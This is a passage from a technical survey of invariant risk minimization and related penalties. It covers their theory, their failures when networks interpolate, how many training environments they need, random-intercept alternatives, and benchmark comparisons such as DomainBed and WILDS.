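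Some stable information exists only in a combination of features. In another simulation, one feature contained the signal plus a shift that differed between environments, and a second contained only the opposite shift, so their sum was stable although neither feature was. Penalising each feature by its own sensitivity destroyed the sum. A penalty that also accounted for how the shifts cancel kept the sum and removed the shortcut, but it required the true sensitivities. Wang and colleagues point out that a finite number of training environments doesn't determine these sensitivities without further assumptions.

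### Networks that fit every training label

The theory describes features with a few weights each, but modern networks often have enough weights to *interpolate*, meaning to fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. When a network interpolates with square loss, the gradient from every training example is zero, so the IGA and Fishr penalties are zero, as are those of IRMv1, V-REx and CLOvE. Raising $\lambda$ then has no effect, whatever features the network uses.

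A better penalty may not help. The overfitting paper by Wald and colleagues proves that in some problems every interpolating method fails, and its argument shows why. An input with label $y=\pm1$ is

$$x=y\,(\mu_c+\theta_e\,\mu_s)+\text{noise}$$

where $\mu_c$ is a stable direction and $\mu_s$ a spurious one perpendicular to it. The strength $\theta_e$ is 1 in the first training environment and, say, 0 in the second, and it can be anything from $-1$ to 1 at test. A linear classifier with weights $v$ is right more often than wrong only if $v\cdot\mu_c+\theta\,v\cdot\mu_s$ is positive. If $v\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $v\cdot\mu_c$, some $\theta$ in the range makes this sum zero or negative, so the worst-case error is at least 50%.

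There are far more dimensions than training examples. Any part of $v$ perpendicular to all the examples is chosen without information about $\mu_c or \mu_s$, and a random choice in so many dimensions is almost certainly useless. The useful part of $v$ is therefore a weighted sum of the training examples. These examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so classifying one correctly with a margin mostly requires giving weight to that example. A classifier that fits the whole first environment has to give weight to every example in it, and each contains the spurious direction at full strength.

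When the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the stable one, there is a 99% probability that every classifier a method can learn this way has a worst-case error of at least 50%. If the second environment is small, a spurious signal of similar strength to the stable one can be enough. An invariant classifier that fits all the training data exists, because $\mu_c$ separates the examples, but nothing in the data reliably distinguishes it from the other classifiers that fit.

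Wald and colleagues simulated this with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. In low dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx, MMD, CORAL and GroupDRO were all more robust than ERM. As the dimension grew and the models began to interpolate, their advantage disappeared. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, though Wald and colleagues believe it extends to others.

### Ways to keep the penalty effective

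The proposed remedy is to apply the invariance condition to a very small model on held-out data. The method splits each environment's examples in half. It fits a separate classifier to each environment on the first half, and these classifiers may interpolate. On the second half, it learns only how to weight the two classifiers' outputs, under the constraint that positive examples have the same average score in both environments. Two weights can't memorise a dataset, so the constraint still has an effect.

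Suppose the spurious strengths are 1 and 0.5. Apart from noise, the first classifier is $\mu_c+\mu_s$ and the second is $\mu_c+0.5\mu_s$. The constraint leads to weights of $-0.5$ and 1, and the spurious parts cancel:

$$-0.5\,(\mu_c+\mu_s)+(\mu_c+0.5\,\mu_s)=0.5\,\mu_c$$

Wald and colleagues prove that this works with finite data if both signals are strong enough, and in their simulations it stayed robust in high dimensions. They also tested it on Waterbirds, penalising the difference in false negative rates between land and water backgrounds. In an ordinary linear model, the penalty reduced that difference until the model had about 1,000 features and began to interpolate. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced it by 20% on average at every model size. Both stages used the whole training set in this experiment, so the result supports the small second stage but does not test the use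 of held-out data.

Retraining only the last layer of a network uses the same idea. The earlier layers stay fixed, so there are far fewer weights to fit. The evidence for this method is good but doesn't depend on an invariance penalty. In the ProME experiments on Waterbirds, refitting the final classifier with equal weight for each group helped more than the invariance penalty did. CLOvE's gains on WILDS may also have come partly from retraining.

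*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* addresses a different weakness, which is that similar training environments give a penalty little to detect. Its method squares the IRMv1 gradient for each example before averaging:

$$J_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_e\bigg[\Big(\frac{d}{dw}\,\ell(wf(X),Y)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\bigg]$$

This quantity is an average over examples, so we can calculate its value in an imagined environment from its values in the real ones. For $0.7X_2$ it is 0.181 in the first training environment and 0.319 in the second. Twice the second minus the first is 0.456, which is exactly its value in an environment where colour is wrong 30% of the time. One version of the method penalises the worst of these extrapolated mixtures within a set limit, and another adds the variance of $J_e$ across environments.

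The new penalty has two drawbacks. Label noise adds to it, so it is 0.1875 in every environment even for the perfectly invariant $0.5X_1$, and a large $\lambda$ still favours the zero predictor. It is also still zero for a network that has memorised its data, so extrapolating from its values gives zero too.

The gains were large on a synthetic regression problem with two similar environments, where the extrapolated version cut the error in the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22. They were smaller for image networks. On Colored MNIST, accuracy rose from 64.7% with IRMv1 to 66.8% with the extrapolated version and 68.1% with the variance version. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy was 75.5% with IRMv1, 72.7% with the extrapolated version and 75.9% with the variance version, all below the 76.7% with ERM.

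### Invariance in language-model training

A small language model can learn to reason by imitating a larger model's written solutions, a process called distillation. It may then solve a problem about money but fail when the same problem is about drug doses. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) treat subject areas as environments. They used GPT-4.5 to rewrite each problem for four areas (mathematics, medicine, law and science) while keeping its logical structure, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results.

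Their method adds nothing to the loss. At each step it computes a separate gradient for each area, and for each weight $d$ it finds the variance $V_d$ of the four gradients. It then multiplies the average gradient by

$$M_d=\exp(-\tau V_d)$$

with $\tau=0.5$. Weights on which the areas agree change as usual, and weights on which they disagree change less. The abbreviation is IGA, but the method is different from Koyama and Yamaguchi's penalty, so the analysis by Wang and colleagues doesn't apply to it. The formula also depends on the scale of the gradients. If they differ by only about 0.01 between areas, $V_d$ is about 0.0001 and $M_d$ is 0.99995, so the mask does almost nothing unless the gradients are large or rescaled.

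On ARB, a set of advanced reasoning problems, accuracy in unfamiliar areas was 65.1% with ordinary training, 69.1% with IRM, 69.8% with V-REx and 79.4% with the mask. Most of the improvement came from the rewritten problems. A model trained on all four areas without the mask scored 75.1%, against 65.8% for one trained on a single area. Across three benchmarks, the extra areas added an average of 8.4 points and the mask another 4.1. Ordinary training on all four areas also beat both penalties, which suggests that the IRM and V-REx models were trained on different data. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the penalties.

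Cheng and colleagues also measured invariance directly, by how much the model's internal representation of a problem varied between its four versions. The variation fell from 0.142 with ordinary training to 0.031. Like other measures based on raw features, this one shrinks when a network merely scales its features down. Building environments by rewriting examples can also inflate test accuracy if the data are not split carefully. In a check of the data split, accuracy on ARB rose to 89.2%, slightly above that of GPT-4.5 itself, when versions of the same problem appeared in both training and test data.

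The same penalties could apply to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and may learn to favour long answers because annotators often do. The environments would be groups of annotators. But annotators can disagree about what makes an answer good, just as hospitals can use different criteria for pneumonia. In that case the environment acts directly on the label, and a penalty for violating predictive invariance would suppress both spurious features and features that matter to some annotators.

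## When invariance in training environments carries over to new ones

A low violation in training predicts good performance in new environments only under assumptions about how they relate to the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues split the inference into two steps. The easier step is to infer low error in all environments from low training error and invariance across all environments, though this has an exception. The harder step is to infer invariance across all environments from invariance in the training environments.

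### Continuous and analytic families of environments

Invariance in the training environments can carry over to new ones only if something limits which environments can occur. Kamath and colleagues therefore study families of environments indexed by a parameter $\theta$, much as $\beta$ indexes the two-bit environments. They ask when a few values of $\theta$ are enough to determine which predictors are invariant for all values.

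Invariance in the training environments can fail to carry over to new ones even when the distributions change continuously with $\theta$. Kamath and colleagues prove that for some continuous family, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, even data from every environment with $\theta<1/4$ give the wrong set of invariant predictors. In a simple family of this kind, colour's error rate stays at 0.2 across the infinitely many training environments with $\theta<1/4$, then rises steadily towards 0.95. A hospital that replaces its scanner could produce data like this.

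The picture changes if the probabilities are *analytic* in $\theta$, which means that near every point they equal their own Taylor series. An analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so the example above can't occur. For a finite set of possible inputs, Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two training environments are enough. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

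1. Fix a representation and one of its values $z$. The difference between the average labels at $z$ in environments $\theta$ and $\theta'$ is an analytic function of the two parameters.
2. Such a function is either zero for every pair or zero only on a set of pairs so thin that a random pair has no chance of landing in it.
3. Finitely many inputs can be grouped into representations in only finitely many ways, so a random pair of environments exposes every representation that isn't invariant.

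In the two-bit problem, training environments with any two different values of $\beta$ are enough for invariance to carry over to new ones. The theorem assumes exact probabilities, so values of 0.1 and 0.101 would suffice in principle, but the violation would be far too small to detect in realistic samples. The proof requires a continuum of training environments when there are infinitely many possible inputs, and also for the IRMv1 condition. Carrying over means less for IRMv1, because the zero-gradient predictor has a penalty of zero at every $\beta$ but still relies on colour.

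### Counting environments in linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues prove their theorem for linear regression. The label is $Y=\gamma^\top Z_1+\varepsilon$, where $Z_1$ holds the stable features and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of them. Other features $Z_2$ may be correlated with the noise in any way. The model's only input is $X$, a vector of $d$ numbers that mixes $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ linearly, but multiplying $X$ by some matrix $\tilde S$ recovers $Z_1$.

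Let $\Phi$ be a linear representation of rank $r$, so that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. The training environments are in *linear general position* if there are more than $d-r+d/r$ of them and, for every nonzero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,x-\mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon]$$

span more than $d-r$ dimensions as $e$ varies. The theorem says that if $\Phi$ then has one classifier that is optimal in every training environment, the resulting predictor is invariant in all environments.

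To prove this, let $v$ be the learned weights on $X$ and let $x=v-\tilde S^\top\gamma$ be their difference from the correct weights. By the normal equations, $\Phi$ sends the vector displayed above to zero in every training environment. Since $\Phi$ has rank $r$, these vectors all lie in its kernel, which has dimension $d-r$. If $x$ weren't zero, general position would make them span more than $d-r$ dimensions, so $x$ must be zero.

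With ten inputs, a representation of rank 1 needs more than 19 environments and one of rank 5 needs more than 7. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and their regression example shows why. There the noise variance $s$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the zero-gradient condition for $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ works out to

$$s\,\big(w_1^2+2w_1w_2+2w_2^2-w_1-2w_2\big)+w_2^2=0$$

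This can hold for two values of $s$ only if the bracket and $w_2^2$ are both zero, so the predictor either uses only the cause or is zero. Two environments are enough here, although the theorem requires more than three.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out exactly how many training environments IRM needs for classification. Their model is a version of the one in Wald and colleagues' calibration theorem, with $d_e$ spurious features, which they call "environmental". If the inputs are a linear mixture of the stable and environmental features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor with more than $d_e$ training environments, except in degenerate cases. With $d_e$ or fewer, if the environmental features' means are linearly independent across environments, some predictor that uses these features meets IRM's constraint and has lower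 risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it instead.

A small case shows how this happens. Suppose there are two environmental features with variance 1. In the first environment only the first feature is informative, with means $\pm(1,0)$, and in the second only the second is, with means $\pm(0,1)$. Each feature is plainly unstable. But their sum divided by $\sqrt2$ has mean $\pm0.71$ and variance 1 in both environments. Add one stable feature with mean $\pm0.5$ and variance 1, and a new environment where the environmental means are $\mp(1,1)$:

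| Predictor | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 69% | 69% |
| Sum of environmental features | 76% | 8% |
| Best combination of the two | 81% | 19% |

The sum has the same joint distribution with the label in both training environments, so no measure that uses only the score and the label can detect a violation. This includes the calibration measures, V-REx and the class-conditional measures. A third training environment would reveal that the sum isn't invariant if its means were $\mp(1,1)$, but not if they were $\pm(0.5,0.5)$, halfway between the other two. So the environments have to differ in the right directions, and having many environments doesn't guarantee that they do.

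Rosenfeld and colleagues' result requires fewer training environments than Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM theorem. With 5 stable and 20 environmental features, and a representation that keeps exactly the stable ones, the first requires more than 20 environments and the second more than 25. Both requirements are hard to verify or meet for images, because nobody knows how many environmental features there are and datasets often have three or four environments.

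### A predictor that looks invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that there may be no useful minimum number of training environments. They construct a predictor by drawing a ball, in the space of environmental features, around the centre of each class in each training environment. The balls are big enough to hold nearly all the training examples. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the stable features. Outside them, it outputs both the stable and environmental features, and the final classifier uses the weights that ERM would choose.

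In high dimensions almost no training example falls outside. If the features have variance 1 and the balls have radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ with $\epsilon>1$, the share outside is at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

With 1,000 environmental features and $\epsilon=1.5$, that is less than one example in 30 trillion. The IRMv1 penalty is roughly proportional to $p^2$, so nobody could distinguish this predictor from the truly invariant one using training data. But if a new environment's class centres differ from every training centre by one standard deviation in each feature, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong on more than about 97% of them.

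This is consistent with the result for analytic families, because the two-piece predictor violates invariance when the probabilities are exact, but by an amount too small to measure.

The theorem shows that IRM's objective fails to rule out such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find one. To learn it, a network would have to change its behaviour sharply in a region with no data. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie.

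Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude more broadly that IRM works only when the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and that ERM would then do just as well. The two-bit example gives reason to doubt the claim about ERM. All four possible inputs occur in both training environments, but the correlation at test ($\beta=0.9$) is far outside the training range. IRM finds the shape predictor in this case, while ERM does not. The training environments need to cover the possible inputs, but that coverage isn't enough to make ERM reliable.

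### How many examples each method needs

All of these theorems assume unlimited data from each environment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples the two methods need. The result depends on the kind of shift.

In the easier case the average label given *all* the inputs is the same everywhere, and only the mix of inputs changes. Both methods then approach the same, correct predictor. Let $|\mathcal H|$ be the number of candidate predictors, $L$ a bound on the loss, $\nu$ the excess risk one will accept and $\delta$ the probability of failure. ERM needs

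$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

examples. IRM has a 4 in place of the 2, plus a separate minimum for estimating the penalty that doesn't grow with $|\mathcal H|$. With a million candidates, $L=1$, $\nu=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, ERM needs about 14,000 examples and IRM about 14,600, so there's little to choose between them.

The harder case includes features that the label causes, or that share a hidden cause with it. ERM then stays biased however much data it gets. IRM comes within a distance $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the right weights, where $\epsilon$ is the penalty one tolerates, given

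$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L'$ bounds the derivative of the loss. With $L'=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 28,000. The requirement grows quickly, because halving the distance means dividing $\epsilon$ by 4, which takes 16 times as many examples. The theorem also assumes a strengthened form of general position. If the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the stable features, the number of environments has to grow like the number of inputs to the power $p$, which for ten inputs and a cubic is on the order of 1,000.

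Ahuja and colleagues tested this on variants of Colored MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. When colour was correlated with the label only because of which images they kept, IRM and ERM did about equally well. On the original version, where the label determines the colour, IRM did much better at every size. When a hidden cause linked colour and label, IRM's test error was 0.45, hardly better than guessing, and ERM's was 0.7.

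*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes collecting at least $A/m+B$ examples from each of $m$ environments, where $A$ and $B$ depend on the accuracy wanted and the complexity of the model. More environments would reduce the data needed from each one, but never below $B$. The rule is plausible but at best a conjecture, because its proof assumes that one classifier trained on the pooled data fits them at least as well as separate classifiers fitted to each environment, when the reverse is true. If two hospitals give opposite labels to the same images, any shared classifier is wrong half the time, yet Zheng's bound on its excess error falls to zero as the data grow. The bound does hold when one classifier is best in every environment, but only because the excess error can't be positive in that case.

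### Invariant predictors whose risk varies

Even with unlimited data and the right set of invariant predictors, training can choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues construct this exception to the easier step from two of their three-valued features. For each feature, the average label at a given value is always 0.3 times that value. No invariant predictor can use both features, because their joint relation to the label changes across environments.

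The distribution of $X_1$ is fixed. The share of examples with $X_2=0$ is $\tfrac13+2\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$. The square-loss risk of $0.3X$ is half of $1-0.09\,P(X\neq0)$, which gives

$$R(0.3X_1)=0.47,\qquad R(0.3X_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta$$

If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM picks $X_2$. Its risk at $\theta=-0.1$ is 0.461. But as $\theta$ approaches $\tfrac13$, $X_2$ is almost always 0 and its risk rises to 0.5, the same as for always predicting zero. The predictor $0.3X_1$ has a lower worst-case risk.

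V-REx penalises invariant predictors for this kind of variation in risk, so it would choose correctly here given a large enough penalty weight. Requiring the joint distribution of representation and label to be the same in every environment would also work. Kamath and colleagues consider that requirement too strict in general, since no representation can meet it when base rates differ. They conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the possible environments.

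### When the environment acts on the label

In every case so far, some informative representation has satisfied predictive invariance. Whether one exists depends on the causal graph, and Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to avoid needing to know the graph. They compute a kernel measure of violation for each of the three invariance conditions and let training concentrate on whichever condition a predictive representation can meet. This assumes that a representation can't meet the wrong conditions without losing accuracy. They report that the method recovers the true structure in synthetic data, but the assumption fails in the two-bit example, where colour meets marginal invariance exactly and predicts the training labels better than shape does.

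When the environment does affect the label directly, as when hospitals diagnose pneumonia by different criteria, predictive invariance usually can't be achieved. Slavutsky and Blei therefore aim for good average performance over new environments drawn from the same population as the training ones, rather than good worst-case performance.

Their main method is a random-intercept model. A network computes a score $h(x)$, and each environment shifts all its scores by its own amount:

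$$P(Y=1\mid x,e)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h(x)+\gamma_e)}},\qquad \gamma_e\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

A hospital with loose criteria has a positive $\gamma_e$. Training estimates $h$ and $\sigma$ together by averaging the likelihood of each hospital's data over all possible shifts, which reduces the pressure on the network to fit differences between hospitals using image features. A new hospital's shift is unknown, so the model averages its predictions over the same distribution, which pulls probabilities towards one half. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 without any shift, and about 0.81 when $\sigma=1.5$. The predicted class doesn't change, because it depends only on the sign of $h(x)$.

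### The cost of enforcing invariance

Slavutsky and Blei split the average risk of a predictor, measured relative to one that knows the environment, into three parts. One is $I(Y;E\mid X)$, the part of the environment's effect that nobody can infer from the input. Another comes from using an imperfect classifier on top of the representation. The remaining part is $I(Y;X\mid Z)$, the information about the label that the representation throws away, and it satisfies

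$$I(Y;X\mid Z)=I(Y;E\mid Z)+I(Y;X\mid E,Z)-I(Y;E\mid X)$$

The first term on the right is the violation of predictive invariance. The second is the information that the discarded parts of the input would still add if the environment were known. Lowering the first term helps only if the second doesn't rise by more than the first falls.

For shape in the two-bit example, the right side is $0+0.312-0.012=0.300$ bits. Shape has zero violation, but dropping colour loses 0.300 bits per image in environments like the training ones.

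Dropping a non-causal feature can increase the violation when the environment directly affects the label. In one of Slavutsky and Blei's simulations, each environment has a number $e$, the causal feature is $c=e+\text{noise}$, the other feature is $s=e+\text{noise}$, and the label is $c+e+\text{noise}$. If $e$ and each noise term have variance 1, a representation with both features has a violation of 0.208 bits. Removing $s$ raises the violation to 0.292 bits and loses 0.085 bits of information about the label, because $s$ provides information about $e$ that $c$ does not.

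Slavutsky and Blei compared the random-intercept model with ERM, IRM, V-REx and, for classification, CLOvE. In simulations of this type, the random-intercept model came close to the lowest possible risk. It also had the lowest risk of these methods when the environment changed the effect of $c$ instead of only adding a shift. That is a little surprising, since the model assumes that the shift is independent of the inputs, and here both inputs contain information about it. On a version of Colored MNIST where colour's effect on the label reversed at test, the model again came closest to the best possible accuracy. A reversed colour effect isn't a shift of all the scores either, so the model's assumptions don't explain this result.

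They also predicted whether molecules would be active in four laboratory tests, treating each group of similar molecules as an environment. The table compares the random-intercept model with the best other method on each score.

| Test | Accuracy, random intercept | Accuracy, best other | ECE, random intercept | ECE, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 90.8% | 88.4% | 0.035 | 0.094 |
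| PCBA-686979 | 82.8% | 79.0% | 0.093 | 0.183 |
| PCBA-504332 | 86.6% | 72.8% | 0.061 | 0.245 |
| PCBA-686978 | 77.1% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.229 |

The model did best on every test, but these results may be weaker evidence than they seem. On the second and third tests, its accuracy was identical to three decimals in every repetition, as it would be if the model always predicted the more common outcome. If so, giving every molecule the same base-rate probability would have given mean squared errors of 0.142 and 0.116, slightly lower than the model's 0.149 and 0.120. The main results don't include AUC, which would settle the question. On tissue images from unseen hospitals, the model again had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss.

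A follow-up, *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues, 2026), assumes instead that environments differ in how common certain hidden states are, such as types of patient. To predict for a new input, its method averages the predictions for the training environments, weighting each by how likely that environment is to have produced the input. Weighting them equally would bias the result. Suppose 20% of patients at one hospital and 80% at another are in a hidden state, and a symptom is nine times as common in that state. For a patient with the symptom, the probability of being in the hidden state is 69% based on the first hospital's data and 97% based on the second's. The plain average is 83%, but the correct figure is 90%, because a patient with the symptom is more likely to come from the second hospital.

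They report better predictions than earlier methods on astronomical, microbiome and intensive-care data. With ideal fitting, though, this weighted average is the best predictor for the pooled training data, which ERM also aims for. Any advantage over ERM must come from learning that predictor more efficiently or from the assumption about hidden states.

Slavutsky and Blei think invariance is the better target when the aim is to find stable mechanisms. For prediction, they expect it to be nearly optimal when the environment has little direct effect on the label and the input reveals the causal features almost completely. They prove a version of this in which the environment has no direct effect on the label and some invariant representation keeps everything useful for prediction. The most compact representation with the lowest average risk is then invariant.

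The choice also depends on how likely a drastic change is. In the two-bit example, the best pooled predictor using both bits has a loss 0.300 bits per image lower than shape alone in environments like the training ones, but 1.18 bits higher when colour is wrong 90% of the time. Shape alone is therefore better on average if more than about a fifth of new environments have colour wrong that often and the rest resemble the training ones. The training data contain no information about that share.

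## Whether lower violation goes with better results on benchmarks

Theory gives conditions under which invariance carries over to new environments, but not how often real data meet them. Benchmarks can show this. They can test whether methods that penalise violation are more accurate than ERM in unseen environments, and whether a model's measured violation predicts its accuracy there, regardless of how the model was trained. Violation may be a good predictor of accuracy even when a penalty fails to beat ERM, because training may not have reduced the violation.

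### Fourteen methods under the same conditions

Early papers on new methods used different datasets, networks and tuning, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) built a shared test called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They ran fourteen methods on seven image datasets, holding out each environment in turn for testing. For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total. Two of the datasets, including Colored MNIST, contain handwritten digits. On the other five, every method fine-tuned ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network.

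They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 candidates:

- *Training-environment validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- *Leave-one-out validation* trains with one training environment missing, measures accuracy on it, and picks the settings with the best average.
- *Oracle selection* picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test environment. Nobody could use this rule in practice, but it gives an idea of what a method could achieve if choosing the settings were easy.

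The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns of figures are averages over all seven datasets. The last two split the oracle results, with the five datasets of photographs and artwork averaged together.

| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-out | Oracle | Oracle, Colored MNIST | Oracle, five real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
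| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 65.6 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| Domain adversary | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 | 57.0 | 63.8 |
| Domain adversary, class-conditional | 65.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 | 59.5 | 64.1 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. In their table, however, CORAL is 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-out validation, though they report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. Their broader conclusion that no method clearly beats ERM holds up well. IRM and V-REx, the two methods in the table most closely tied to predictive invariance, trail ERM on average under every rule.

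The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. On the five real datasets, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 5.3 points, while CORAL, with training-environment validation, gained only 1.3 points over ERM. The paper's figure for the network change is 3.7 points because its average includes the two digit datasets, which don't use these networks.

Under that rule, IRM and V-REx trail ERM mostly because of DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, paintings and drawings. ERM scored 40.9% on it, IRM 33.9% and V-REx 33.6%. Without DomainNet, V-REx is level with ERM and IRM is about a quarter of a point behind. MMD scored 23.4% on DomainNet with a standard error of 9.5 points, so some of its runs probably failed to train. These penalties may therefore be harder to optimise on large datasets, which is a different problem from being the wrong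 objective.

### Why the gains were small

One explanation is that the selection rule rejected the invariant models. On Colored MNIST with training-environment validation, thirteen of the fourteen methods scored between 51% and 53%, and the two-bit example shows why. If the test environment has $\beta=0.9$, ERM follows colour and is right 10% of the time. If the test environment is either of the other two, the training data include the $\beta=0.9$ environment and the colour correlations nearly cancel, so ERM follows shape and is right 75% of the time. Its average over the three cases is 53%. An invariant network would score 75% in all three, but when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.2 in training, it has lower validation accuracy than a network that uses colour, so the rule rejects it.

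Leave-one-out validation fails in a different way. Suppose the training environments have $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.9$. A network trained on only one of them learns to use colour in a way that is wrong in the other, where it scores about 15% on average. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule selects it. If the rule selects such a network in two of the three cases and the third gives 10%, the overall average is 36.7%, which is ERM's score under this rule.

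Oracle selection removes this obstacle, and IRM then beats ERM by 10 points on Colored MNIST. But IRM still does worse than ERM on all five real datasets, by 4.4 points on average. Selecting on in-distribution data therefore explains IRM's weak results on Colored MNIST, but not those on real images.

Another explanation is that correlations in the real datasets don't reverse. Features that predict the label in photographs usually still help in paintings, only less, so discarding them lowers accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that these datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect some labelled cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test. If the shifts are mild, results on these benchmarks are weak evidence about the cases that motivated IRM.

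It is also unclear how much the penalties reduced violation. The hyperparameter search included settings in which many of the methods behave like ERM, and DomainBed ranks methods by accuracy alone. When IRM and ERM tie in accuracy, their models may have had equally high violation. This could also happen if the networks fit all their training labels, because most penalties are then zero. A fairer test would report each model's violation on held-out data next to its accuracy.

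The number of environments matters too. The theorems for linear models require more training environments than spurious features, and these datasets have only a few environments. But Nguyen and colleagues found that with a fixed training budget, accuracy in the unseen environment first rose and then fell as they added training environments. They attribute the fall to the growing number of constraints, although a fixed budget may also mean less training on each environment. Their alternative divides the network into several "experts" and aligns features only among the environments that use the same expert. It held up better as they added environments.

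### Newer comparisons

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles benchmarks from shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, regions and camera locations. These address the complaint that benchmark shifts are unrealistic, but invariance penalties haven't clearly done better on them either. Among the models that Wald and colleagues started from, IRM beat ERM on only one of three datasets.

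In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran ERM and IRM on two WILDS datasets, with ResNet-50 and five runs each. On FMoW's satellite images, both methods had 46.7% accuracy overall, and in the worst region ERM scored 30.7% and IRM 29.1%. On iWildCam, where the task is to identify 182 species in wildlife camera photos, ERM scored 42.3% and IRM 34.6%. These accuracies varied widely between runs. The difference is clearer in macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, where ERM scored 11.2 and IRM 6.2.

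The penalties did better on the molecular data of Slavutsky and Blei. Averaged over the four laboratory tests, accuracy was 72.6% for ERM, 72.1% for V-REx, 74.1% for IRM and 76.7% for CLOvE, which beat ERM on three of the four. CLOvE also had the lowest average calibration error of these methods. But the standard deviation between runs was as high as 25 points. On two of the tests, all four methods also scored lower than always predicting the more common outcome probably would have, so their ranking is weak evidence for any of them.

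These 2026 comparisons use ResNet-50 and a small graph network, so they don't show whether the penalties help large pretrained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that accuracy in new environments depends mainly on how good the pretrained network is, in which case a penalty would help less. Cheng and colleagues' language-model experiments fit this suspicion, since ordinary training beat both IRM and V-REx there, though perhaps on different data.

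### Whether measured violation predicts accuracy

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, studied what predicts accuracy in a new environment. They trained about 12,000 networks by ERM on rotated digits and two of DomainBed's photograph and artwork collections, with 100 random settings for each choice of training environments. They then checked how well different measures ranked the networks by test error.

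Their starting point was a well-known bound by Ben-David and colleagues:

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training-environment error}+d+\lambda^*$$

The first term on the right is the error on held-out examples from the training environments. The distance $d$, much like a probe, reflects how well a classifier can tell training features from test features. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier could have.

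In the two-bit example, $d$ is zero because colour has the same distribution in every environment, yet a classifier that follows colour has an error of 0.15 in training and 0.90 at test. The best single classifier predicts the opposite of what colour suggests, and its errors of 0.85 in training and 0.10 at test add up to $\lambda^*=0.95$. The bound holds, since 0.90 is less than $0.15+0+0.95=1.10$, but it is large mainly because of $\lambda^*$, which nobody can compute without test labels.

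In the trained networks, the problem was usually the reverse. Many networks did well in the new environment even though a classifier could easily tell its features from the training features, so $d$ was large and the bound was loose. With $\lambda^*$ included, one version of the bound had a rank correlation of 0.50 with test error. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.14. (A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure orders the networks perfectly, and 0 means no relation.)

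The table gives the rank correlation between some of the measures and test error. "Combined" means that a regression also uses the error in the training environments, either with one formula for all test environments or with a separate formula for each.

| Measure | Alone | Combined, one formula | Combined, separate formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the training environments | 0.71 | – | – |
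| Probe-based distance, training to test | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Distance between means and covariances | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average uncertainty of test predictions | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

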